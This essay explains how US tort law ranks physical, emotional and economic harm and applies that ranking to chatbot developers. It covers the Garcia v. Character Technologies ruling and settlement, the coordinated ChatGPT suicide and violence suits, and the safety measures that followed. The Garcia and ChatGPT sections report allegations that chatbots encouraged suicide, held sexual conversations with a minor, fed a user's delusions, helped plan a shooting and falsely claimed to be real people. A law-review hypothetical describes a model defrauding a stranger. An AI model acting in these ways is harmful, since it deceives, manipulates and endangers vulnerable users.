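# Legal categories of harm and what chatbot developers measure and prevent

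## How tort law sorts physical, emotional and economic harm

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets people who are harmed sue whoever caused the harm for money, called damages. In the United States, judges have made most of this law, case by case and state by state, and they now apply it to the companies that build chatbots. The prospect of paying damages gives those companies a reason to prevent harm, but a much stronger one for some harms than for others. Courts readily compensate physical injury, but they limit compensation for emotional distress and limit it further for financial loss without any other injury.

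Suppose a woman uploads a blood test and a chatbot wrongly tells her that she has an incurable cancer and may as well stop taking her heart medication. In one version, she stops and has a heart attack. In another, she keeps taking it but believes the diagnosis, and is severely depressed for eight months before a doctor reads the same test and corrects the mistake. In a third, she takes the news calmly, quits her job and spends all her retirement savings on a long trip, but her health doesn't suffer. The chatbot's error and the developer's level of care are the same in all three versions.

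Her lawyer would probably start with negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. In *Hedgepeth v. Whitman Walker Clinic*, a decision of the District of Columbia's highest court, Judge Ruiz (2011) gives the elements: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, the defendant breached it, and the breach was a close enough cause of an injury. Courts sort kinds of harm mostly through the duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care against causing a given kind of harm. The court decides whether that duty exists before anyone considers whether the defendant was careless, and without a duty the claim fails.

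The lawyer might add a product liability claim, under which a maker or seller is liable for harm from a defective product, including one with a dangerous design or a missing warning. That can reduce what the plaintiff has to prove about carelessness, but the type of harm still matters. Farnsworth explains in *The Economic Loss Rule* that anyone injured by an exploding toaster has a tort claim against the seller, while the buyer of a toaster that won't toast has only the remedies that contract law provides.

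The woman's lawsuit over the heart attack is fairly ordinary. She still has to prove that the developer was careless or the chatbot defective, and that the bad advice caused the heart attack, but no judge will dismiss the case because of the type of harm she suffered. To sue over the depression, she needs an exception to a rule against recovery, and the lost savings require a different exception that is probably harder to find.

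### The general rule for each kind of harm

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes systematic summaries of judge-made law called Restatements. Courts do not have to follow them but rely on them heavily. The current series, the Restatement (Third) of Torts, has a general rule for each version of the story.

People whose conduct creates a risk to others ordinarily have a duty to use reasonable care to avoid physically harming them, according to a Restatement comment reproduced in CALI's casebook chapter *Negligence*. Lawyers usually count property damage as physical harm too. California's courts similarly presume that the defendant owed a duty in cases of injury to person or property, then ask whether some policy reason justifies an exception. Justice Cuéllar set out this approach for a unanimous state supreme court in *Southern California Gas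 Leak Cases* (2019).

Tort law imposes a general duty to avoid carelessly causing physical harm, but not emotional distress. For distress, the Restatement lists the situations in which a limited duty arises. A 2007 draft of the rule, which Ruiz quotes, has two. The first is when the defendant's negligence puts the plaintiff in immediate danger of bodily harm and that danger causes the distress. Many courts call this the "zone of danger". The second is when the negligence occurs in one of a few kinds of activity or relationship where carelessness is "especially likely" to cause serious emotional disturbance. A separate provision lets close relatives recover if they witness a serious injury to a family member as it happens.

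The claim in *Hedgepeth* depended on the second situation. A doctor at a Washington clinic wrongly told Terry Hedgepeth that he was HIV positive, and he lived with the diagnosis for five years before another clinic corrected it. He presented evidence of severe clinical depression and damage to his working and personal life. The trial court and an appeals panel rejected his claim because the false diagnosis had never put his body in danger. The full appeals court revived it in 2011. It held that a defendant owes a duty when negligence is especially likely to cause serious distress and the defendant either has taken on an obligation to look after the plaintiff's emotional well-being or has a relationship with the plaintiff that necessarily involves it. It found that testing and treating someone for HIV met these conditions.

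If the chatbot had been a doctor, the woman's eight months of depression would look a lot like Hedgepeth's five years. Because it was a chatbot, her claim depends on whether a court likens the developer to a clinic or to a shop, and shops tend to win such cases. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts have rarely accepted the seller-customer relationship as a basis for this kind of duty. One of his examples is a New Jersey case in which vegetarians unsuccessfully sued a restaurant for the distress of having eaten meat there.

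Pure economic loss means money lost without injury to the claimant's body or property. Under the Restatement's 2012 draft, as Cuéllar quotes it, there is "no general duty to avoid the unintentional infliction of economic loss on ..." Clients can still sue their lawyers and accountants for negligent work, and someone who supplies information for another person to rely on may be liable for getting it wrong. California also protects people a transaction was meant to benefit, such as an intended heir who loses an inheritance because a notary botched the will.

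Authorities differ on how hostile this rule is to new claims. The California court calls recovery for pure economic loss "the exception, not the rule." Farnsworth, the Restatement's lead drafter on economic harm, thinks a presumption against liability is a mistake. He says a duty has to rest on some specific ground, but a court facing a new situation should not presume either way whether one exists. He also points out that plaintiffs win tort damages for pure economic loss every day. This matters when comparing the bottom two categories, because someone who lost savings to a careless accountant is in a far better legal position than a stranger whom the accountant merely upset.

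In the California case, a gas storage facility near Los Angeles began leaking in October 2015 and leaked for four months. Residents of the nearby suburb of Porter Ranch reported headaches, dizziness and breathing problems. About 15,000 people relocated because of the leak. Local businesses lost customers, among them a taekwondo school, a day care, restaurants and hair salons, and some said the trade never came back. The businesses that sued alleged only lost income, not injury to people or property, and the court held that the gas company had owed them no duty. Cuéllar acknowledged that the rule opens the courts to people with "slight physical injury" and closes them to others with "devastating purely economic losses", but called it the "least-worst rule" available.

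### What a physical injury unlocks

The category of harm also affects how much a successful claim is worth. Once a defendant has negligently caused a physical injury, the plaintiff can recover for the injury and for much of what follows from it, including lost wages and mental suffering. Lawyers call the damages for mental suffering "parasitic" because they depend on the claim for bodily injury. Ruiz traces the idea in the District of Columbia to an 1896 decision that treated mental suffering as an ordinary item of damages when it accompanied a bodily injury, but refused to compensate damage to the nervous system on its own.

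In an invented example, the woman's heart attack costs $20,000 in hospital bills, she loses $60,000 in wages while she recovers, and a jury values her anguish at $100,000. A developer that loses the case owes $180,000, of which the hospital bills are only a ninth. If she had depression instead of a heart attack, with the same anguish and the same months off work, she would have $160,000 in losses but no physical injury. She could claim all of it if she fit one of the exceptions for distress, because wages lost through an actionable emotional injury aren't "pure" economic loss under the definition Cuéllar uses. Otherwise, her negligence claim would be worth nothing.

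This makes small physical injuries very useful to a plaintiff. An older rule in the District of Columbia allowed claims for distress only after a physical impact, and the court once accepted the presence of surgical gauze in a patient's body as sufficient impact. The later zone-of-danger rule also produced odd results. A diner who might have swallowed part of a worm could sue for distress, but a mother who watched her child being scalded in a bathtub could not, because she had never been in danger herself.

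A plaintiff who cannot sue in tort may still have a contract claim, and chatbot users have usually agreed to terms of service. But even a successful contract claim brings smaller damages. Justice Corrigan (2024), in *Rattagan v. Uber Technologies, Inc*, explains that contract damages generally cover only losses that the parties had in mind or could reasonably have foreseen when they made the deal. These damages generally exclude emotional distress, and punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct, are never available for breach of contract alone.

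Tort law treats deliberate wrongs differently. A victim of fraud can sue for purely financial losses, and a person whose outrageous conduct intentionally or recklessly causes severe distress is liable for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Neither claim helps much against a developer whose fault was careless training or testing. Ramakrishnan calls the result a "remedial black hole". He imagines a model that cheats a stranger out of money to keep its user's online business profitable. If a person did that, the victim could sue for fraud. Here there is no human fraudster, and the developer that failed to test for such behavior owed no duty of care against pure economic loss.

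He proposes a new duty to take care not to release models that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it. He stops short of a general duty to protect users from severe distress, partly because people could then sue developers for retiring a model they had grown attached to. His proposal seems right within its scope, but it doesn't cover the woman with the blood test, because her chatbot made what looked like an honest mistake, which resembles no intentional tort.

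### Why the courts draw these lines

Courts rank physical harm above emotional harm, and emotional harm above economic harm. The reasons judges give are mostly about what courts can manage, rather than which harms matter most. Farnsworth considers the argument that "it's only money" and calls it "mostly nonsense", because a large financial loss, such as those caused by Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, can be far graver than a small personal injury.

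Courts at first worried that plaintiffs would fake emotional distress and that defendants would have no good way to disprove it. They also feared many suits over trivial slights. A 1939 decision that Ruiz quotes defended "the privilege of being careless whether we inflict mental distress on our neighbors." By 1990, the District of Columbia's court had largely abandoned the argument that distress was too hard to verify. Diagnosis had improved, and it made little sense to hold that doctors could trace a mental injury to an accident only if the plaintiff had also suffered a physical impact.

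The fear of unlimited liability outlasted those objections, and it applies to honest claims as much as to false ones, because one careless act can distress a huge number of people. California tried letting judges decide case by case whether a plaintiff's distress was foreseeable, but the results were so inconsistent that the state's supreme court returned to fixed rules in 1989. Scholars debate whether the whole division rests on an outdated belief that mind and body are separate. *Physical-Emotional Distinction in Tort* offers a more charitable reading, in which the distinction is a rule of thumb that helps judges reach decisions. The history above fits that reading reasonably well, but this doesn't mean the rule is a good one.

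Financial losses spread even more easily than distress. When a careless driver wrecks a bridge, the people hurt in the crash are few and easy to identify. But shops on the far side lose customers, their suppliers lose orders, and the suppliers' workers lose shifts, and all these losses are foreseeable. In the gas leak case, the businesses proposed limiting claims to a five-mile radius. Cuéllar saw no reason to pay a business 4.9 miles from the leak but not one at 5.1 miles, or to pay only businesses when their employees had lost wages too. New Jersey's highest court had tried a looser test in 1985, in a case about an airline shut out of its terminal by a railroad fire. Courts in other states have almost always declined to follow it.

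Insurance is another reason for the same result. A restaurant knows roughly what a month's closure would cost and can insure against it. An insurer asked to cover a gas company for every dollar lost in the surrounding economy would have no sensible way to set a price.

People can also often protect themselves against pure economic loss by contract. Most such losses come from transactions that went badly, so the person who lost money usually had a chance beforehand to investigate, buy insurance or bargain for a guarantee. Farnsworth argues that tort claims would undo those arrangements. Money can replace lost money but not a lost leg, so financial risk is easier to trade in advance.

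These reasons apply unevenly to chatbots. The woman with the blood test has an account, the developer knows how many accounts there are, and her loss came directly from a conversation with its product. The California court acknowledged in a footnote that the internet might be different, but declined to say whether its line-drawing problems "persist (or dissipate) in cyberspace." Still, a popular chatbot has so many users that the developer's potential liability could be large even if it can identify all of them. The argument from contract formally applies to her, but it assumes a buyer who can weigh the risk and negotiate over it. Farnsworth himself defends the exception for lawyers and accountants partly on the ground that clients can't bargain effectively over complex professional judgments. People who ask a chatbot to read a blood test are in much the same position, although the chatbot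 has no professional license.

English law also compensates physical injury more readily than other harm. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary of a 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, strict liability for defective products covers death, personal injury and damage to private property. The Taskforce considers this liability probably relevant to AI only when the AI is inside a physical product, such as a household appliance. For false statements, it points to negligent misrepresentation, under which a business may be liable if it presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf.

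### What the ranking predicts about developers

Judges already assume that companies respond to these lines. The trial judge in the gas leak case would have let the businesses sue because companies that don't bear the full cost of their accidents "will underinvest in precautions." The supreme court disagreed about the outcome but reasoned similarly about incentives. Cuéllar imagined a company that cares only about its own costs. If it pays only for injuries to people and property, it has every reason to welcome a large evacuation. If it must also pay for lost business inside the evacuation zone, it has a reason to keep the zone small, perhaps by telling officials less than it knows.

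Lawsuits are one pressure among several. The gas company told the court that it had spent about $450 million on remedial measures and agreed to pay another $120 million in a settlement with local authorities, none of which depended on the businesses' claims. Liability can also discourage companies from looking for risks, and Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to make AI developers less willing to investigate and disclose risks that nobody yet understands well. If he is right, a developer's published safety tests might understate its work on harms it can be sued over.

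With that caution, the prediction is that developers will put most effort into the harms that lead to recoverable losses. Suicide, violence and dangerous medical advice should get the most testing and prevention. Distress that never becomes a physical injury should get much less, and lost savings less still. Harms like reduced autonomy and weaker friendships should come last, because they fit none of the three categories. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the possible harms of companion chatbots. A developer that thought death was the worst outcome would also start with suicide, violence and dangerous medical advice, so the most useful evidence will come from harms that are serious but hard to sue over, like the woman's eight months of depression.

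## Garcia v. Character Technologies: a death and a dismissed claim for distress

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after ten months of conversation with chatbots on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer that October, seeking compensation for his death and for her own emotional distress. In May 2025 a federal judge let the claims over the death go forward and dismissed the claim for distress.

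### What Garcia alleged

Character.AI offers "characters", chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or roles such as a teacher or a therapist. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded its operator, Character Technologies, in 2021. Google rehired both men in August 2024 under a $2.7 billion deal that also gave it a license to the company's language model. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google.

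The case never reached trial, so her claims remain allegations. Garcia (2024) alleges in *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* that Setzer started using the app in April 2023 and talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one called Daenerys. Characters had sexual conversations with him even though he had mentioned his age, and Daenerys told him she loved him. He lost interest in his classes and slept so little that his school cited him six times for lateness. He paid for a $9.99 monthly subscription with a card meant for school snacks. A therapist saw him five times in late 2023 and diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, but didn't know about the app.

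Garcia also alleged that when her son mentioned suicide, the Daenerys character kept bringing it up. It asked whether he had a plan, and when he expressed doubts about one, it replied that they were no reason not to go through with it. On February 23, 2024, his parents took away his phone after he got into trouble at school. He wrote in his journal that he could not stop thinking about "Dany". Five days later he found the phone and told the character he was coming home to her. It encouraged him, and he died that evening.

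Apart from lost sleep, nearly all the harm in this account before the last day is emotional. Garcia said the company could have prevented it with a safer design. Her complaint suggested limiting the app to adults, adding clearer warnings and parental controls, and making the characters seem less human.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a valid legal claim. Judge Anne Conway's *Order* (2025), issued in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, therefore does not determine whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

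Product liability applies only to products, and Character Technologies argued that it provided a service. The legal text that Florida follows gives only tangible examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts have also generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. They have rejected product liability claims over *Dungeons & Dragons* books and over video games that plaintiffs blamed for killings.

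Conway relied on a Florida trial court's decision about Lyft, the ride-hailing company, to distinguish those cases. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who alleged that the app was defective because it distracted drivers. The trial court treated the app as a product because the alleged defect was in the app itself, not in any idea it expressed.

Conway sorted Garcia's allegations the same way. She treated the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content. The design allegations were that the app didn't check ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters imitate human habits such as stuttering and pausing to type. She held that the app is a product for the claims that arise from its design. She linked the two groups, reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects."

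That link is easy to accept for age checks, since a working one could have kept a 14-year-old out, whatever the characters wrote. It is harder to accept for human mannerisms, because that alleged defect consists largely of words the model produces. In a March 2025 filing reported in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, Garcia's lawyers argued that the fault lay in designing a chatbot that the defendants knew, or should have known, would behave this way. On that view almost any harmful reply is a design defect, because a developer's training decisions affect everything a model writes. Conway did not go that far. A developer could learn from her order that missing age checks and reporting tools create a risk of liability, but much less about what its characters may say.

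She also let Garcia pursue claims against Google as a component maker and for aiding Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Garcia had alleged that Google built the first version of the underlying model and later supplied computing services suited to Character Technologies' needs.

### The free speech defense

The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's protection of free speech, barred every claim. Had it succeeded, it would have defeated the claims over the death as well as the claim for distress.

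A chatbot has no constitutional rights, but its users may have a right to receive what it generates. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. The Supreme Court had once let a beer seller rely on the rights of young men whom a state law prevented from buying beer.

She then asked whether a chatbot's output is speech. The defendants compared the characters to computer-controlled figures in video games and to people on social media, since courts protect speech in both settings. Conway thought they had not explained the resemblance, or why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech." In her view, speech has to express something. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's doubt, raised in a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media, that any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. At such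 an early stage of the case, Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech.

This left the question open. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from the free speech advocacy group FIRE, calls her analysis "cursory". The criticism seems fair, because the Supreme Court protected video games partly for their characters, dialogue and plot, and a conversation with Daenerys has all three. But the defense would have been weaker against the design allegations, since a missing age check expresses little.

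### Suicide and the chain of causation

Suicide made the negligence claims harder to prove. Courts traditionally treated it as a deliberate act by the person who died, which broke the chain of causation between someone else's carelessness and the death. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a man injured in a train collision became mentally ill and killed himself eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that his own act, not the railroad's negligence, was the legal cause of his death.

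Courts have since made exceptions. Hospitals and jails can be liable because taking custody of people gives them a duty to protect those people from foreseeable self-harm. A defendant can also be liable if its wrongdoing caused a mental illness so severe that the person could no longer control the act. Many courts now ask more generally whether the suicide was foreseeable.

The defendants in *Garcia* framed the issue as one of duty. In Florida, a defendant is not liable for another person's suicide unless it had a legal duty to prevent it, and courts usually find that duty only where the defendant had custody and control of the person. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son. She argued that its control over the app was enough, but Conway noted that she cited no authority for this.

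The claim survived under a broader rule from a 1992 case about a man whose digging machine struck an underground power cable. Florida's supreme court held in that case that people have a duty of care whenever their activity creates a foreseeable risk of harming others. They must also be in a position to control the risk. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew the dangers, partly because Google's own researchers had warned that people would read too much meaning into a model's text. Conway held that releasing the app to the public created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control.

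This reasoning largely avoids the problem of suicide. If a general foreseeable risk is enough, plaintiffs would hardly ever need to show custody. Conway also didn't discuss whether the suicide broke the chain of causation, so the defendants could have raised that argument later. Garcia would still have had to prove that the conversations caused her son's death.

### The claims that survived and the one that didn't

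The wrongful death claim depended on the other alleged wrongs, and it went forward with them. Conway allowed the failure-to-warn claim because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. Conway also allowed a claim that the sexual conversations broke a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16. She wrote that neither side had offered more than conclusory statements on that point.

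Two consumer claims also survived. One was for deceptive trade practices, because many characters insisted that they were real people. The other sought the return of benefits that the company had unfairly kept, namely Setzer's subscription fees and personal data. Neither claim depends on a death, but the fees would come to well under $100, since he subscribed from late 2023 until February 2024.

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Garcia brought it for her own distress at losing her son, not for his distress in the months before. Conway reasoned first that conduct outrageous enough for such a claim in Florida "typically requires offensive physical contact", and that sexually explicit remarks alone are not enough. All of Setzer's conversations took place through his phone or another device. Second,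 even if the conduct was outrageous, the defendants had directed it at Setzer and not at his mother, who wasn't present and didn't know about it. Conway cited a case in which parents could not recover for their distress at discovering that someone had sexually abused their daughter, because they had not been there when it happened.

Setzer himself could have overcome the second objection, but not the first, because a chatbot can't touch anyone. If Florida's courts expect physical contact, hardly any user could win this kind of claim against a developer. The word "typically" leaves some room for exceptions, though Conway found nothing in these allegations that came close to qualifying.

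### What the death added

Losing the distress claim probably cost Garcia little money, because Florida's wrongful death statute lets the parents of a dead child recover for their own mental suffering. She could still be compensated for her grief as a consequence of her son's death, though not as a separate injury. She asked for this in her complaint, along with funeral expenses, his therapy bills and the costs of his trouble at school.

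Suppose instead that Setzer had lived, that his parents had found the conversations in March 2024, and that he had stopped using the app and recovered after a year of treatment. The characters' messages, the missing age check and the company's knowledge of the risks would be the same. But Florida still generally requires a physical impact or injury before someone can recover damages for distress caused by negligence. In *R.J. v. Humana of Florida* (1995), the state's supreme court applied that requirement to a patient wrongly told that he had HIV. Terry Hedgepeth won in the District of Columbia on almost the same facts.

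Without a death, Setzer's lawyers could have argued that months of lost sleep were a physical injury, relied on the law against simulated sexual activity, or asked for the subscription money back. But their case would have rested entirely on the manipulation. In the real lawsuit, the manipulation mattered legally mostly because it explained how he died.

### Settlement and bankruptcy

A court filing of January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with the company, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The parties did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contained no admission of liability. Some of the families in these cases alleged psychological harm to children who had not died. That the defendants settled those claims too is some evidence that such claims have value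 in practice. Without the amounts, it is impossible to say how much a death added to a settlement.

After the parties agreed to settle, the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The final steps may have taken longer, since Moen's survey of court records, *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), dates the dismissal of the settled Character.AI cases to October 2026.

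The company was bankrupt by then. Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) mentions serious revenue problems as well as the lawsuits, so liability may not have been the main cause. Disney agreed to buy some of the assets for $20 million, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026).

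Moen reports that, as of October 25, 2026, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, including the defendants in the later suits over ChatGPT. Conway's order is an early ruling by one trial judge, and other courts don't have to follow it. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope". Because Garcia's case settled, nobody will find out whether her victory would have lasted.

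### What Character.AI changed for minors

The first change came before the lawsuit. Garcia says in her complaint that the app's age rating in Apple's store rose from 12+ to 17+ around July 2024, about five months after her son's death.

Character.AI announced its main measure against self-harm the day after Garcia sued. She filed on October 22, 2024, and TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes a company post dated October 23 that announced a pop-up directing users to a suicide prevention hotline when the system detected certain keywords. The company had presumably been working on the pop-up before the suit.

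On the day of the suit, the company also introduced changes to block sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. On December 12, shortly after a second lawsuit, it announced a separate model for teenagers. *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens* reports that this model had tighter limits, particularly on romantic content. Minors could also no longer edit characters' replies, which they could have used to add material that the filters would block.

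Measures against attachment were weaker at first. The December package included a notice to users after an hour of chatting, according to Inquirer's *Character.AI retrains chatbot for teen safety following lawsuits* (2024). THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) explains that in March 2025, two months before the ruling, the company began offering parents a weekly report of how long their child spent on the app and with which characters, but not what they discussed. These features might help a family notice a problem like Setzer's, but they don't stop a character from telling a teenager that it loves him.

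On October 29, 2025, five months after the ruling and ten weeks before the settlement, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25 and limit it to two hours a day until then, as Fortune (2025) reported. This was the company's strongest measure against attachment up to then, and it came close to the adults-only app that Garcia had proposed. How well it works depends on the company's age checks, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that these were already raising questions.

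The company addressed self-harm first and attachment last, which is roughly the order liability would predict. Concern about deaths could also explain this order, as could the fact that a pop-up triggered by keywords is much easier to build than a less addictive chatbot. Liability explains less well why the company acted on sexual content as early as on self-harm, because explicit messages alone rarely support a claim for distress in Florida. Criminal law and public disgust are more likely explanations.

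It is also hard to attribute the ban to the ruling. According to MLex (2025), the company mentioned questions from regulators when it announced the ban. Political pressure was growing too. A month earlier, Garcia (2025) had told a Senate committee that the app's memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". The company also had relatively few declared minors to lose. Edwards (2025), in *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, reports that the app has about 20 million monthly users and that fewer than 10% of them said they were minors. Some teenagers surely lied about their age, though.

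Still, the lawsuits probably helped make attachment a concern for the company, because the families presented it as a cause of their children's deaths. Adults, who can become just as attached to a character, kept access to open-ended chat.

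## The ChatGPT suicide and violence lawsuits and the tests OpenAI added

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued its developer, OpenAI, on August 26, 2025. The same day, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post about how ChatGPT treats users in crisis. Over the following year, the company added tests and safeguards for suicide, violence, psychosis and emotional attachment. In more than 30 other suits, users or their families blame ChatGPT for deaths, attacks or mental illness.

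OpenAI has published scores, dates and some of its reasons, so its record reveals more than Character.AI's about how lawsuits affect safety work.

### The suits over suicides

The Raines allege that their son first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, and that it later discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. One of their claims is product liability. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT is a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

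Seven more suits followed in November 2025. Four were over the suicides of Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking (26) and Joe Ceccanti (48). Survivors brought the other three over damage to their own mental health. Shamblin told ChatGPT around 4 a.m. that it was time to end his life. His family alleges that ChatGPT replied with a farewell that included the words "you did good."

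The families in these four cases also rely on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety law can count as proof of carelessness. The argument might also help with causation, since a law against encouraging suicide rests on the premise that encouragement can contribute to it. But the law covers only deliberate acts. ChatGPT can't commit a crime, and the families would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted these people to die, a situation close to Ramakrishnan's "remedial black hole".

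On January 30, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court agreed to coordinate the California cases, so one judge would handle their shared evidence and legal questions. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 and notes that one plaintiffs' lawyer objected. Murphy paused the cases until a trial judge took over.

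More lawsuits followed. In June, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organization that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced a suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, and two suits by survivors.

Habib died in April 2026, six months after OpenAI announced its main improvements for users in crisis. His father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticized the deaths of ancient Stoics. Habib began expressing suicidal thoughts in late March. On April 22 he told ChatGPT that he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and it allegedly helped him. If the allegations are true, the updated models missed a fairly explicit warning.

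According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated suits before him by December 1, 2026. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service. If the court agrees, the product liability claims would fail but the negligence claims would remain. Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about its design, but her order doesn't bind a California court. As far as news reports show, Schulman had not decided the question or set a trial date by early December.

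### The suits over violence

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI in California state court, and his sued in federal court. Both claimed that ChatGPT had fed Soelberg's delusions. ChatGPT allegedly built him a world "flooded with conspiracies against him", with Soelberg at its center "as a warrior with divine purpose", according to a description quoted by Courthouse News.

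OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the Soelberg case because of a similar case in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 and accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law. He found that the state proceedings would not resolve all the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His ruling allowed the estate to continue its suit in federal court, but did not decide whether OpenAI is liable to the family of a man who killed someone or to the family of the woman he killed.

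Other suits concern a shooting at Florida State University on April 17, 2025. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports that Reese Gourley, whom the gunman injured, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court in August 2026. The widow of a man killed in the attack has also sued, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it.

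Bullet wounds and deaths are among the harms that tort law compensates most readily, and the victims never agreed to ChatGPT's terms of service. But suing OpenAI is difficult because someone else committed the crime. OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company also argued that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

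Conway's reasoning in *Garcia* would help the plaintiffs because she treated a general, foreseeable risk as enough. Another federal judge applying Florida law could take the same approach, but might well hesitate to extend it from a user's own death to a stranger's murder. OpenAI has also raised a First Amendment defense, which the parties were still arguing about in October 2026 (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

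### Reporting users to the police

OpenAI's policy for reporting users to the police covers only physical harm to other people. OpenAI said in August 2025 that a small team reviews conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt others, and can ban the account. If the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company may refer the case to law enforcement. At that time OpenAI did not refer users who were at risk of harming themselves, because it considered those conversations too private.

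In June 2025 OpenAI suspended the account of a user in British Columbia after reviewing what she had written. Staff discussed whether to tell the authorities and decided the conversations didn't meet the threshold. On February 10, 2026, the user, then 18, carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge that left nine people dead, including her. The province's premier suggested that OpenAI might have been able to prevent it.

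The law is unsettled on whether a company in this position has a duty to act. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, looks to the law on therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a patient at a university hospital told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who questioned him and let him go, and he later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient is likely to attack someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

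The duty covers people whom the therapist could reasonably identify as victims. California therapists can satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states with a mandatory duty to warn or protect, 17 that permit therapists to disclose a threat, and four with neither.

OpenAI's threshold for reporting is stricter than *Tarasoff* about timing because it requires a danger to be imminent, not just serious. It is looser about victims because the company may report a threat against people it can't identify. If chatbot companies had the same duty as therapists, OpenAI might still not have been required to report the Tumbler Ridge user, depending on whether she had indicated whom she might attack. OpenAI and the authorities have not released her conversations.

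Lior favors a narrow duty that would arise once automated systems have flagged a conversation. The objections are serious. Trained therapists are poor at predicting violence, and a company's reviewers may have less training and have never met the user. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack, and a filter flags all of them along with one in every 10,000 other users. The police would receive about 10,100 names, and 99% of those people would be harmless. Human review would shorten the list, but the reviewers would have to read thousands of private conversations.

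A duty that depends on what a company knows could also encourage companies to stop looking. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defense, which seems likely for a large developer that already runs these filters. It is less clear how a court would treat a small company that had never built them.

Lior would consider extending the duty to users who may harm themselves. Her example is *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini encouraged his son to die so that the son and Gemini could "be together." According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, but Google never restricted it. There may be no obvious person to warn about a suicidal user, so Lior suggests that users could name an emergency contact in advance.

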